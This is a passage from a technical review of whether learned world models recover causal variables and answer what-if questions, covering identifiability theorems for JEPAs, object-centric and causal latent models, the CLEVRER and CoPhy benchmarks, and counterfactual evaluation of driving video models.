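In the robot hand experiment, however, the cube's position, speed and rotation all respond to the same touches, so the researchers scored them as a single variable. The method can therefore find the cube without separating its position from its speed, and the editing problem in the car example remains.

### When nobody knows what changed

von Kügelgen and colleagues don't need a log of actions at all. Their method learns from several datasets, each collected under a different intervention on the same system, without being told which variable each intervention affected. The causal relations and the function that turns variables into images can take almost any smooth form.

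The interventions must be perfect, meaning they cut a variable off from all its usual causes. An intervention that only changed a variable's disturbance would leave open the alternative description in which no variable influences any other. For two variables, one ordinary dataset and one perfect intervention on each variable are enough, provided the original and changed mechanisms don't match in a very unlikely way. For more variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues require two different perfect interventions on each one. The learner must be told which two datasets come from interventions on the same variable, but not which variable it is.

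Perfect interventions are a strict requirement for robots. A perfect intervention would set an arm's speed regardless of its previous speed, but a motor command usually adds to the existing speed, so the new speed still depends on the old one.

Even then, the method recovers the variables without names, and each only up to an invertible rescaling. It can identify the causal graph and how strongly one variable influences another, but not which feature value corresponds to 6 metres per second. A few labelled examples could supply the units.

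### What a JEPA can recover

Two theorems from 2026 apply these ideas to JEPAs. Klindt and colleagues study LeJEPA, which doesn't use actions. It trains an encoder to give similar features to nearby observations while keeping the features normally distributed overall.

In their theorem, the state consists of independent, normally distributed variables, each of which changes according to

z' = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

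Here η is fresh noise and ρ is the correlation between a variable's successive values. (This ρ is unrelated to the interaction ratio.) If ρ = 0.9, a linear feature of the state has a correlation of 0.9 with its next value, a purely quadratic feature 0.81, and a purely cubic one 0.73. Any nonlinear distortion therefore makes the features of nearby observations less similar, and the best encoder recovers the state up to a rotation or reflection, which rules out the spiral. They also prove that, among worlds with independent variables, additive noise and an unchanging distribution, only normally distributed variables guarantee linear recovery.

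This rotation doesn't harm a planner that relies only on distances, and neither does the one that Zhang and colleagues' theorem for JEPAs with actions leaves undetermined. But the sum and difference in the car example are, apart from scale, a rotation and reflection of position and speed. A model that satisfies either theorem could therefore plan perfectly and still give the wrong answer when someone edits one of its coordinates.

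Klindt and colleagues tested LeJEPA on Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from the random process in the theorem, a linear function of the angles explained up to 95% of the variance in the features. When the images came from a policy trained to reach goals, it explained at most 50%. The features still contained much of the state, since a linear function of them recovered about 80% of the variance in each angle at the best spacing between frames. The policy's data broke several assumptions: the angles weren't normally distributed, one joint was more predictable than the other, and the angles wrapped around at their limits. We therefore can't tell which of these caused the failure. Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting data with exploration that resembles a random walk.

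### How seven actions can separate three variables

In *I Act Therefore I Am*, Liu, Huang and Shi (2026) use actions to remove the rotation. In their setting, each variable depends on the previous state, the action and its own independent disturbance. Training rewards accurate predictions of the next features' distribution and encourages the features to spread out. If the actions change the mechanisms in enough different ways, the best encoder recovers the variables separately, up to their order and an invertible rescaling of each.

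The condition concerns the logarithm of the probability density of each variable's next value. At any point, an action can change the slope and curvature of this function, which gives 2d numbers per action for d variables. The theorem requires 2d + 1 actions, so three variables need seven. One action serves as a baseline, and the changes that the others make relative to it must be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the rest.

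If the disturbances are normally distributed, the curvature depends only on their variance. To meet the condition, actions must then change how noisy each variable is as well as its average. Commands that only shift the average aren't enough, however many there are.

The proof also requires training to reach a theoretical minimum of the loss, at which the features are spread evenly over a d-dimensional cube. Since each feature depends on only one variable, this even spread is possible only if the true variables are statistically independent at any given moment. The positions of a robot's gripper and the block it is pushing are usually not independent.

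In simulations, Liu and colleagues tested their model, A-JEPA, both with and without these conditions. They paired each true variable with a learned feature and averaged the absolute values of the rank correlations, so a score of 1 means perfect separation. With five variables, the score was 0.857 for five different actions and 0.959 for fifty. The theorem requires eleven, so the model did fairly well with fewer than the minimum and continued to improve beyond it.

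The most damaging violation was incomplete observation, with the score falling from 0.958 to 0.531 as parts of the observations were removed. Allowing actions to change only the averages, or only the variances, also reduced the score. Replacing normally distributed noise with two heavier-tailed kinds made little difference, but uniform noise did more harm. Incomplete observation is probably the most important of these problems for a camera, which can't see friction or the back of an object.

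Tests on images confirmed that a model can preserve the state without separating its variables. On a simulated task where a robot moves a cube, a nonlinear readout from a competing JEPA explained 98.9% of the variance in the true state, but that JEPA's separation score was only 0.485. A-JEPA's separation score was 0.865 on this task and 0.620 on pushing a T-shaped block, both in the runs used to choose its number of features.

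Liu and colleagues also edited individual features on Reacher. Changing the feature matched to the joint nearer the base also moved the outer part of the arm, while changing the feature for the outer joint mostly affected only that joint. This matches how a two-part arm should respond to interventions. The result is weaker evidence that the model discovered the direction of causation, because the model's design only allowed lower-numbered features to influence higher-numbered ones. However, training could still determine which joint got the lower number.

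In another experiment, models were trained on recordings of three kinds of robot and tested on two others. After 20 predicted steps, A-JEPA's predictions still explained more than 90% of the variance in the features of the real future images. One competing model's predictions explained 1% for one robot and 52% for the other. But the test measured how accurately each model predicted its own features, and nobody checked whether those features matched physical variables.

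### Do robust agents need a causal model?

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, start from an agent's behaviour and prove what the agent must have learned. Suppose an agent looks at a barometer and decides whether to cancel a picnic. A low reading usually means a storm is likely, but if somebody has set the barometer by hand, the reading provides no information about the weather. An agent that chooses well in both situations must treat the reading as a symptom of the weather and not as its cause.

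An agent's choices can also reveal probabilities. Suppose somebody resets the barometer on a certain share of days. As that share grows, a low reading becomes weaker evidence of a storm, and at some point the best decision changes. That point depends on how likely storms are and how reliable the barometer normally is. We could work out the causal model the agent acts on by observing its decisions under many such interventions.

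The theorem applies to almost all decision problems of this kind. If an agent is optimal under every shift, its choices determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect its reward. If the agent is only nearly optimal, its choices determine an approximate model, which becomes more accurate as the agent's losses shrink.

"Every shift" here includes changing any relevant variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value, and random mixtures of such changes. The agent is told which shift has happened. The best decision must differ between some of the shifts, since otherwise the agent could do well by always making the same choice. Finally, the agent's decision must not affect the variables that determine its reward, just as cancelling a picnic doesn't affect the weather. That excludes most robot control, although a 2026 paper by Ceriscioli and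 Mohan, which Liu and colleagues cite, extends the result to decisions that do affect those variables.

The theorem shows that an agent couldn't be this robust without having learned causes, but it doesn't imply that a model trained on recordings will learn them. Success in a handful of unfamiliar environments is also much weaker evidence of causal learning than success under every shift. The theorem takes the variables as given, so it doesn't solve how to find them in images. And the causal model it guarantees describes the effects of interventions, not what would have happened in a particular event.

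### Separate variables still leave the coupling open

The guarantees for CITRIS, BISCUIT and the JEPAs, and the result for unknown interventions, are based on the distributions of observations. Relabelling the hidden disturbance differently for each action leaves these distributions unchanged. So even if a model has recovered position and speed exactly and can predict the average result of changing either one, the data don't determine the coupling. Brehmer and colleagues avoid part of this problem by training on paired samples from before and after an unknown intervention. But von Kügelgen and colleagues classify pairs that share the values of some variables as counterfactual data, which are harder to obtain.

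Rescaling a variable can also make residual reuse inexact. For example, if a disturbance adds to a car's position but the model stores the exponential of position, the disturbance multiplies the stored value. Under the theorem of Liu and colleagues, some rescaling is unavoidable for ordinary physical quantities, because each feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The equal-rank rule still gives the same answer when a variable is rescaled in the same way under both actions, because the rescaling either keeps every rank or reverses all of them.

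Separating the variables can also narrow the possible couplings, if we assume that each variable has its own disturbance. In the earlier map example, the outcome 3 metres from its centre could correspond to any point on a circle under another action. If one disturbance affects only the north–south position and another only the east–west position, both smoothly and invertibly, then each coordinate must either keep its rank or reverse it. This leaves at most four points on the circle. Choosing among them requires knowing whether a disturbance that pushes north under one action also pushes north under the other, and likewise for east.

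## Do object-centric and causal latent models answer what-if questions better?

The methods in the last section look for separate variables in a model's features. Object-centric models have part of that separation built in. Their state is a set of vectors called slots, each intended to hold one object. The model predicts a slot's next value from its own past and from the other slots. Causal latent models add a graph of which parts of the state influence which others.

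Yang and colleagues use the example of a robot pushing a red block into a blue one to explain why structure should help. If the model has a separate part for each contact, replacing the push with a grasp may remove the collision, and nothing else has to change. The model can also apply the same contact rules to a table with ten blocks. Zidan and colleagues argue that in a state without such divisions, changing one action can cause "widespread and unstructured changes".

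Structure could also help with counterfactual queries in particular. Suppose somebody bumps the table during the push and the cup slides 2 centimetres. A model that predicts what a grasp would have done from the earlier history alone can't account for the bump. But if neither action affects the cup, a structured model can copy the cup's observed position, which includes the effect of the bump. Recordings can't fully verify that neither action affects the cup, because two actions can have the same distribution of outcomes and still produce different outcomes in almost every event. For the red block, which the gripper touches, the coupling between the outcomes of the push and the grasp is as uncertain as before.

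The opposing prediction is that an unstructured model will do just as well with the same data and compute. If a push never moves a distant cup, training will correct a network that predicts it does. Built-in structure can even make predictions worse, because an encoder that splits one block between two slots may lose information the predictor needs.

*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) lists object structure among the things that can help a world model answer what-if questions, along with action data, causal assumptions and other grounding signals. But dividing a scene into objects doesn't reveal what an action does to them. Testing whether the division helps requires comparing models that differ only in structure and checking their answers against outcomes produced with the same hidden disturbance, and few studies do both.

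### CLEVRER and other older benchmarks

CLEVRER, which Yi and colleagues introduced in 2020, is a set of questions about synthetic videos in which simple objects move and collide. Some questions ask what is in the video, what caused a collision or what will happen next. The counterfactual questions ask what would have happened without a particular object. Each counterfactual question has several answer options, and a system gets credit for the question only if it judges all of them correctly.

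These queries are counterfactual in the sense used here because they concern an event the system has watched. But they remove an object instead of changing an agent's action, and the simulator adds no fresh randomness. They therefore test whether a system can work out the consequences of a change, but they hardly test the coupling.

*Deterministic Event-Graph Substrates as World Models for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026) compares three systems. NS-DR, which was published with the benchmark, detects objects, simulates their motion with a learned model and applies symbolic rules. It was trained on detailed labels of objects and events. Aloe is a neural network that applies attention to learned object features and was trained on questions paired with their answers. The event-graph system applies fixed rules to a graph of what happened. The table shows the share of questions each system got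 completely right.

| Question type | NS-DR | Event graph | Aloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| What caused this? | 79.6% | 99.9% | 96.0% |
| What happens next? | 68.7% | 69.5% | 87.5% |
| What if this object were absent? | 42.2% | 59.9% | 75.6% |

The event graph was almost perfect at explaining what happened, but Aloe was much better at predicting what would happen. Knowing which objects hit each other isn't enough to predict the outcome when an object takes a path that never appeared in the video.

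In *Think before You Simulate*, Ishay, Yang and colleagues (2025) use a causal graph more productively, to decide which objects to simulate and from which frame. In one of their examples, a cyan object hits a green one at frame 30, green hits blue at frame 55, and purple hits cyan at frame 100. The question is what would happen without the blue object. Removing it can't affect green before frame 55, and doesn't affect purple or cyan. The method keeps the recorded paths wherever it can and simulates only green, starting at frame 55. If the simulated green object hits something else, the method starts simulating that object as well.

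A simulation that started at the first frame accumulated so much error that it missed the collision between the purple and cyan objects, even though the original video showed it. The new method kept that collision and also found a new one between the green and orange objects. It outperformed earlier systems that used the same perception and simulation modules, and Ishay and colleagues reported the best results on CLEVRER at the time. The gain came from reusing observed outcomes for objects that the change doesn't affect, as in the cup example.

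Recent video-language models do well on CLEVRER without slots. In *Does the Model Use What It Cites?* (2026), a small model trained on the benchmark judged 90.6% of individual answers correctly, although this figure covers all question types and isn't comparable with those in the table.

High scores can also have little to do with the video. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) tested models on 105 counterfactual questions before and after further training. The accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 37.1% to 41.9% with the video, and by more without it, from 17.1% to 27.6%. The model may have learned the answer format, or which answers are common. Another model, Gemma, gained 22.9 points with the video and only 5.7 without it, so the problem doesn't affect every model equally.

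CoPhy (Baradel and colleagues, 2020) is closer to the counterfactual queries in the boat example. A model is given a video of a scene, such as a tower of blocks falling. It is then given the starting scene with one object moved or removed, and must predict the new outcome. Mass and friction are the same in both runs but invisible in a still image, so the model must infer them from the first run. The training data contain both outcomes, and the original method also learned from the objects' true positions. Filtered-CoPhy (Janny and colleagues, 2022) predicted images without using position labels. It also excluded scenes that a model could solve without inferring the hidden properties.

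In both versions, the ground truth holds the hidden properties fixed, and paired training data determine the coupling. But mass and friction stay constant throughout a scene, so these benchmarks don't test disturbances that are new at every step. The 2026 models discussed below were tested on other tasks, so their results don't show how well they would do on CoPhy.

*Causal World Models* (Li and colleagues, 2020) proposed a model for this kind of problem. According to Yang and colleagues, the model infers each object's hidden physical properties and uses a structural model to predict the results of interventions.

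*Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ke et al., 2021) tests models on interventional questions instead, where they must predict what an action would do. The models learned from images and actions, without counterfactual outcomes. In the chemistry environment, changing one object's colour can change the colours of others according to a hidden causal graph. Ke and colleagues concluded that structure and modularity in a model can help.

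A more recent test of the same families of models doesn't show this advantage. Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*, measured how often each model's prediction was closer to the correct outcome than to any other candidate. In the chemistry environment, a model that stores the whole scene as a single vector scored 99.92% after ten steps, and the best model with a separate vector for each object scored 99.91%.

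### Hiding objects during training

C-JEPA is an object-centric model whose training forces it to use the relations between objects. In *Causal-JEPA*, Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) take slots from a frozen image encoder and hide the history of some of them after the first frame, which identifies the object. The model has to predict the future and also reconstruct the hidden histories from the other objects. For example, a sudden change in a visible ball's direction is evidence of where a hidden ball was. At test time, the model is given every object's history and predicts only the future.

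They tested the method on CLEVRER with two encoders, VideoSAUR and SAVi. The table shows the share of counterfactual questions answered correctly.

| Objects hidden in training | With VideoSAUR | With SAVi |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.7% | 41.1% |
| 1 | 49.7% | 43.1% |
| 2 | 50.3% | 60.2% |
| 3 | 63.6% | 43.8% |
| 4 | 68.8% | 34.1% |

The models in each column have the same architecture and slots, so this is good evidence that hiding objects caused the gains. But the best number of objects to hide depends on the encoder, and with SAVi, hiding four was worse than hiding none. Two other object-centric models, SlotFormer and OCVP-Seq, scored 47.3% and 56.1% with SAVi, compared with 60.2% for the best C-JEPA.

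The scores are less informative about counterfactual prediction than they seem, because C-JEPA never simulates the scene without the removed object. It extends the recorded 128-frame video to 160 frames, and Aloe then answers the question from the resulting slots. Aloe has trained on CLEVRER's questions, with direct supervision on counterfactual answers. Hiding objects apparently makes the slots more useful to Aloe, but the what-if reasoning takes place in Aloe. Even the best score is below the 75.6% published for Aloe with its own object features.

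The experiment also can't show whether slots help, because every model in it has them. Nam and colleagues left out models without slots because Aloe needs slots as input.

Hiding an object changes the model's input but not what happens in the world. Suppose two boats drift in the same unrecorded current. If one is hidden, the other is a good clue to its position, so training rewards the model for connecting them. But neither boat affects the other, so a model that mistook this correlation for an influence would wrongly predict that turning one boat's rudder changes the other's course.

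Nam and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They use "causal" for predictive relations that run forward in time and remain stable when objects are hidden, and they don't claim to identify causes. They called the method "Latent Interventions" in the paper's original title and "Latent Masking" in the published one.

They also compared models with and without slots on planning, which requires only interventional answers. The task was Push-T, in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a goal. DINO-WM, a world model without slots, predicts features for 196 image patches. All the models in the table start from features of the DINOv2 image encoder.

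| Model | State | Planning success |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Image patches | 91.3% |
| DINO-WM's predictor | Slots | 60.7% |
| C-JEPA without hidden objects | Slots | 76.0% |
| C-JEPA | Slots | 88.7% |

Replacing patches with slots, with the predictor unchanged, reduced success by about 31 percentage points. Better training recovered most of the drop, but the model without slots was still about 3 points ahead. Slots were more efficient, using about 1% as many numbers as patches and cutting the time to plan 50 trajectories from 5,763 seconds to 673. Faster planning might matter more than the 3-point gap on a robot with limited time to choose an action.

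### Do better slots make the causal objective unnecessary?

Slots can fail to match objects. In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) found that VideoSAUR, the encoder behind C-JEPA's best results, splits single objects across several slots and mixes them with the background. They replaced it with SlotContrast, which gives the agent, the block and the goal one slot each on Push-T.

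To test whether this matters, they took SlotContrast encoders from different stages of training and trained the same kind of world model on each. Planning success on Push-T correlated at 0.96 and 0.94 with two standard measures of how well slots match objects. The gains levelled off once the slots were good, and on a second task with a cube they levelled off early. Later encoders may also have had features that were better in other ways, so the correlation doesn't prove that the division into objects caused all of the improvement.

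They then varied the training method. C-JEPA's planning model had also received proprioception, the robot's own record of its position. The table compares models with and without this input and the hidden-object objective.

| Encoder | Proprioception | Hidden objects | Planning success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast | No | No | 84.7% |
| VideoSAUR | No | No | 74.7% |
| VideoSAUR | Yes | No | 73.3% |
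| VideoSAUR | Yes | Yes | 85.3% |

The simplest model with good slots did about as well as the full C-JEPA method with poor ones. Without proprioception, hiding objects made planning worse with both encoders. Hiding objects helped only when the slots were poor and the model had proprioception, so Nazirjonov and colleagues suspect that the model used the robot's recorded position as a shortcut instead of learning how objects interact. This weakens the causal interpretation of C-JEPA's planning results, though it doesn't explain the gains on CLEVRER.

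Slots should also help when a scene changes in ways the training data didn't include. When the researchers changed how objects looked, the slot model had the highest success rates and DINO-WM's fell only moderately, while LeWM, an unstructured model that learned its own image features, failed badly. But LeWM differs from the other two in both its state and its image features. DINO-WM, which has pretrained features but no slots, was nearly as robust as the slot model, which suggests that pretrained features account for most of the difference. The slot model used a newer version of those features, though, so the comparison isn't perfectly matched. All the models failed when an object's shape changed, which alters how it responds to contact.

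These are planning tests, and none of them uses the outcome of an earlier event. They show that good slots can help a model compare actions more reliably, but they don't test whether it can predict what would have happened in the same event if another action had been taken.

### Adding a causal graph to the state

Ding and colleagues added a causal layer to existing world models. The layer maps a model's features to variables connected by a learned graph without loops, then maps those variables back to features. They train the ordinary world model first, then the causal layer, then the world model's predictor again. Where possible, they also use the simulator's true state as a label when training the causal layer.

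To test the result, Ding and colleagues changed part of the simulator's state, for example by moving one object, and ran the simulator forward. The model had to pick the resulting image from a set of candidates. They call this counterfactual retrieval, but the query is interventional in the sense used here, because the model doesn't use the original outcome to infer a disturbance. The distinction makes no difference in a deterministic system, such as three bodies attracting each other by gravity.

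They applied the layer to eight models in four environments. In the three-body environment, the average share of correct first choices rose from 12.4% to 23.7%. Two models gained about 30 percentage points each, which accounts for two thirds of this improvement. The layer raised the score in 21 of the 32 comparisons, lowered it in ten and left it unchanged in one. One chemistry model's accuracy on ordinary one-step prediction fell from 99.5% to 16.0%.

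An experiment with one of the three-body models raises doubts about how much the causal graph contributes. The original model scored 11.5% and the full method 31.0%. Removing only the causal layer from the full method still gave 27.7%, so about five sixths of the gain remained. The extra training and the labels, which the original models lacked, are more likely explanations for the gain. On a measure that also gives credit for ranking the correct outcome second or third, the original model scored slightly higher than the full method (53.0 against 52.2).

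In the paper's main comparison, the same kind of model with the causal layer scored 15.0% in the same environment, less than half the 31.0% in this experiment. The default settings use one random seed, so some of the smaller differences could be noise.

The same results allow a rough comparison of two groups of models. Four of the eight models store the scene as a single vector, and the other four store a separate vector for each object. The table gives the best score from each group.

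| Environment | Single vector | Separate objects | Single vector with causal layer | Separate objects with causal layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three bodies | 10.5% | 22.5% | 41.0% | 41.0% |
| Chemistry | 52.6% | 28.3% | 35.9% | 29.6% |
| 2D shapes | 65.8% | 67.1% | 67.8% | 68.5% |
| 3D cubes | 39.9% | 30.6% | 41.7% | 30.9% |

Neither kind of model is consistently better. Models with single-vector states were clearly better in two environments, models with separate objects were clearly better in one before the causal layer was added, and results in the rest were close. Choosing the best of four models makes these figures somewhat optimistic, but they fit the opposing prediction better than the claim that structure is necessary.

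### Does counterfactual training data help?

In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) changed the training data and kept the model the same. They simulated two balls moving in a box. The world model receives noisy measurements of the balls' positions and velocities, and it has a hidden state of 192 numbers with no slots.

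The researchers trained three sets of models with the same architecture and training budget. The first set trained only on ordinary trajectories. The second also trained on trajectories in which the simulator changed one component of a ball's velocity and continued from there. The third trained on both of these kinds and on trajectories in which both components changed. In the test, the models had to predict the next twelve steps after a change to both components of one ball's velocity.

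| Training data | Predictions that met all the accuracy criteria | Error at the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trajectories | 88.1% | 0.179 |
| With one component changed | 95.7% | 0.130 |
| With one or both components changed | 96.1% | 0.050 |

Models trained without edited trajectories already made correct predictions most of the time. This makes sense because ordinary trajectories contain balls with many different velocities, and an edited ball follows the same laws as any other. Training on edited data made the predictions more precise. The last set of models was trained on the same kind of change used in the test, which partly explains its low error.

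Liu and Chen also edited the hidden state directly. They found that four directions in the 192-dimensional state were enough to specify a change in one velocity component. After a single edit along these directions, the model continued on its own for twelve steps and usually followed the correct new path. Two of three newly trained models met all the criteria, and the third narrowly failed one.

After one step, less than 3% of the edit's measured influence remained in its four directions, and the rest had spread through the hidden state. Zidan and colleagues warn about this kind of widespread change, yet the predicted paths were still mostly right. To answer a what-if query, a model needs to confine the predicted change to the right objects, which it can do without keeping the change in one part of its internal state.

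Editing position didn't work. The intended edit passed the basic accuracy test, but so did a random edit and no edit at all, and the model didn't reliably distinguish editing one ball from editing the other. A what-if test therefore needs controls that should fail, because a small change may alter the future so little that any answer looks correct.

The simulator is deterministic, so the true outcomes hold everything else fixed, but there is no hidden disturbance to infer. The edits set a ball's state directly, not through an action. The results are evidence about training data for interventional queries in a small, well-observed world.

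In *Do-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) studied the effects of actions by saving a simulator's state and running it twice with the same noise, once with the action of interest and once with a reference action, such as doing nothing. Their model learns to predict the difference between the two results. They also trained a second model on the same runs, but as separate examples, to test whether comparing the runs helps apart from the extra data.

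On Push-T, Resani and Shi continued training an existing unstructured model. Adding the comparison reduced the error in the predicted effect of an action by 28%, measured in the model's own features. But on a test set with a more ordinary mixture of actions, the error in the block's predicted movement was 3% higher when the block moved. When they trained and tested on experts' natural action sequences, the error in predicted movement fell by 13.5%.

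In a second simulator, CausalWorld, where a robot finger pushes a block, the comparison reduced the error in predicted effects by about 20% when mass and friction changed. However, models trained with it from the beginning had errors about 50% larger in their ordinary predictions. Adding the comparison only at the end of training avoided this increase and still reduced the error in predicted effects under changed physics by 13%.

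Part of the benefit probably comes from additive disturbances cancelling out of the difference, which gives the model a cleaner training target. At test time, however, the model receives only the history and an action, not the outcome of the event, so it answers interventional queries even though it was trained on counterfactual pairs.

Resani and Shi also tested whether a model learns causal structure by itself. In an artificial system with four objects and three irrelevant variables, each action directly changed one object, and the change then spread to others. The irrelevant variables were correlated with the action during training. A model that had to send each action into a single slot sent it to an irrelevant variable's slot in every test case. When training also used the paired runs to show which slot changed first, the model sent the action to the correct object's slot 99.95% of the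 time.

Yet a model with no mechanism for choosing a slot had the lowest error in predicting the effects of actions. At least in this system, accurate prediction therefore neither required the correct structure nor produced it. The structure also became impossible to recover when the recorded frames were too far apart in time. If A affects B and B affects C between two frames, the recording looks the same as if A had affected both directly. In a related experiment, the accuracy of the recovered direct links fell from 0.999 to 0.337 as the number of steps between frames increased, while the prediction error hardly changed.

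Resani and Shi compared their method with their own version of C-JEPA's hidden-object training, using slots from C-JEPA's encoder. Their method had 30% lower ordinary prediction error and 12% lower error in predicting effects. The hidden-object model did no better than chance at predicting what would respond to an action. Paired runs contain information that hiding objects can't provide, so these results are better evidence for collecting paired runs than for any particular architecture.

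### A graph that changes with the action

Yang and colleagues propose WhatIf, a model that addresses a limitation of fixed causal graphs. Whether the red block influences the blue one depends on what the robot does, because a push may bring them into contact and a grasp may prevent it. A graph with permanent links can't represent this well, and it has no natural way to add a new object.

After inferring the hidden physics of the event, the model builds a new graph for each possible action to specify which objects will influence each other and how strongly. It represents the existence of a link separately from its strength, so a harder push can strengthen a link without creating a new one. Objects of the same type share rules, which lets the model handle scenes with different numbers of objects. When predicting several steps, the model rebuilds the graph at each step because moving one object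 can create or prevent later contacts.

The graphs also limit what WhatIf's version of residual reuse can change. An object that receives no influence under either action keeps its observed position exactly. This would give the right answer for the cup on the bumped table only if the graph is correct. Training encourages graphs with few links, so the model might omit a weak influence and then copy a position that the new action would have changed.

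Yang and colleagues describe their model, prove some of its properties and set out a plan for experiments, but they have not yet reported any experimental results. Their paper therefore provides no evidence so far that a graph built for each action improves what-if answers.

The plan includes most of the comparisons that the other studies lack. The ground truth would come from paired simulator runs that hold the disturbance fixed. Yang and colleagues would report training on ordinary data separately from training on paired outcomes. The competing models include unstructured world models and networks that connect every object to every other. Further tests would remove the changing graph, the inferred physics or the paired data one at a time. Another test would let the behaviour policy use information that the model doesn't receive, to check whether hidden confounding makes the answers fail.

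## Do video and driving world models answer what-if questions?

Most of the models in the last section ran in small simulated worlds. The largest world models generate video, and their developers often describe what these models do as counterfactual.

### What developers mean by "counterfactual"

The 2024 paper on the driving model Vista describes counterfactual reasoning as an emergent ability of world models, citing video that Vista generated under abnormal driving actions. Zhang and colleagues, who ran the CARLA study mentioned earlier, quote a similar claim from the developers of Drive-WM, which generates views from several cameras around a car. Both models receive only the history and a new action, so they answer interventional queries.

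Google DeepMind (2024) used the heading "Generating counterfactuals" for sets of Genie 2 videos that start from the same frame and continue under different actions. In Google DeepMind's *Genie 3*, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) apply the term to changes that a user types in, such as different weather or a new character. These changes can prepare agents for unexpected situations. Both kinds of query are also interventional, though they concern an invented world. Answering them is enough for training an agent, because the agent needs varied experience, not the truth about a past event.

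Waymo's model comes closest to answering a counterfactual query, because it can simulate a recorded drive along a different route. The query is counterfactual only if the model also uses what was recorded after the two routes diverged, and Waymo doesn't say in its announcement whether it does. Waymo emphasises that the video stays realistic far from the original route, but video of invented traffic could be realistic too.

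*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* calls the missing requirement the same-world constraint. Without it, two videos may each look plausible but differ in hidden background factors. *CG-World* (2026), a dataset for training and testing world models, applies a similar rule to its labels. A simulated branch with a different action counts as an "action intervention". A "strict counterfactual" must also start from a fully recorded event, keep that event's outside circumstances fixed, and record the effect in that individual case.

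### Running the same drive three times

Zhang and colleagues built a test that Vista and similar models could fail. Each case in it has a camera car and one other vehicle, which pulls out of a side street, cuts in ahead or brakes. Both vehicles follow fixed scripts, and CARLA runs each scene three times:

- The factual run has the camera car driving as recorded, and the event happens.
- The counterfactual run has the camera car accelerating, slowing down or stopping, and the event still happens.
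- The event-free run has the same change in driving, but the other vehicle never makes its move.

Each video lasts 2.5 seconds. The first 1.5 seconds are the same in all three runs, apart from small rendering differences, and the models must predict the last second. The 186 cases come from 72 starting arrangements in three simulated towns.

The main measure, the recovered fraction, shows whether a prediction looks more like the counterfactual run P or the event-free run U. Let s be the similarity between two videos, which the researchers calculate by comparing image features frame by frame, so that identical videos score 1. For a prediction Y,

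recovered fraction = ½ + [s(Y, P) − s(Y, U)] / (2[1 − s(P, U)])

A prediction identical to U leaves out the event entirely and scores 0, while one identical to P scores 1. Any video that is equally similar to both runs scores 0.5, even a blurred or irrelevant one, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that the model reproduced half of the event. For example, if P and U have a similarity of 0.90, a prediction with a similarity of 0.80 to P and 0.82 to U scores 0.4, though it isn't a close match to either.

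Zhang and colleagues tested Vista and DrivingWorld, which generate video in different ways. In a direct prediction, the model receives only the shared history and the new path. The table shows recovered fractions based on DINOv2 features, along with results for a method that also uses the rest of the factual video.

| Event | Vista, direct | Vista, with factual video | DrivingWorld, direct | DrivingWorld, with factual video |
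|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car leaves side street | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Car cuts in | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Car ahead brakes | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| All cases | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.67 |

The side-street cases are the clearest test because the event first becomes visible after the shared history ends, so neither model has any information about it. The low direct scores therefore show that the models were answering a different question, not that they are poor at predicting traffic. The braking cases are harder to interpret because a car ahead looks larger both when it brakes and when the camera car speeds up.

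### Moving recorded evidence into a new view

The method with higher scores doesn't retrain either model. It first estimates how far away each point in the factual video is, which turns every frame into a cloud of coloured points in space. Since the camera's position on both paths is known, the method then works out where each point would have appeared from the other path. The world model fills in the parts of the new view that remain empty, such as the area behind a parked bus. Finally, the method puts back any recorded pixels that the world model has blurred.

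Nearly all the gain came from the geometry. When the researchers moved the recorded pixels and filled the gaps with the original direct prediction, the recovered fraction was already 0.68 for Vista and 0.67 for DrivingWorld. The later steps mainly improved the images. They reduced LPIPS, a measure of visual difference from the correct video, from 0.195 to 0.169 for Vista and from 0.238 to 0.211 for DrivingWorld.

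The researchers also checked whether the evidence had to come from the right moment and the right drive. With a single factual frame for each predicted one, the recovered fractions were 0.66 and 0.67. Using frames from half a second earlier lowered them to about 0.4. Frames from a different drive with a similar event still gave 0.62 and 0.64, but their LPIPS scores were above 0.55, worse than those of the direct predictions. The recovered fraction therefore shows whether the right kind of event happened, and LPIPS is needed to check that it was this particular event.

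These results are good evidence that a model needs the factual outcome to answer a counterfactual query, but the benchmark makes the rest of the problem easy. The other vehicle follows a script, so the new action changes only the camera's position and leaves no uncertainty about the coupling. The method can copy the other car for the same reason that an object-centric model could copy the cup on the bumped table. Zhang and colleagues limit their claims to about a second, before other drivers have time to react. Over a longer period, copying would be wrong. For example, a pedestrian who would have stopped if the car had slowed down would keep walking in the copied video. The evidence also comes entirely from simulation, whose images differ from the ones the two models were trained on.

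Models can also make the opposite mistake and change something the action wouldn't have affected. *ACT-Bench* (2024), which tested Vista and another driving model, describes cases where an instruction for the camera car to slow down and stop also made the car in front stop. Hidden confounding is a likely explanation. In ordinary recordings, drivers often stop because the car ahead is stopping, so a model can learn to treat a driver's braking as evidence that the car ahead is stopping too.

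### Sharing noise between two branches

An interactive video model generates each new stretch of video from the earlier frames, the user's action and random noise. If x is the video, a the action and n the noise, step k is

xₖ₊₁ = G(x₀, …, xₖ, aₖ, nₖ)

Running the model twice with different actions usually changes the noise as well, so the two videos may differ for reasons unrelated to the actions. *Twin Rollouts* (Ma, Shi and Xu, 2026) proposes storing the noise from the first run and reusing it in a second run that branches off partway through, with the same earlier frames but different actions. Abduction is exact here because the program recorded the noise and doesn't have to infer it.

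This only works for video that the model generated itself. For a real video, such as a dashcam recording, the model's random numbers have to be estimated from the video, and methods for doing this recover them only approximately.

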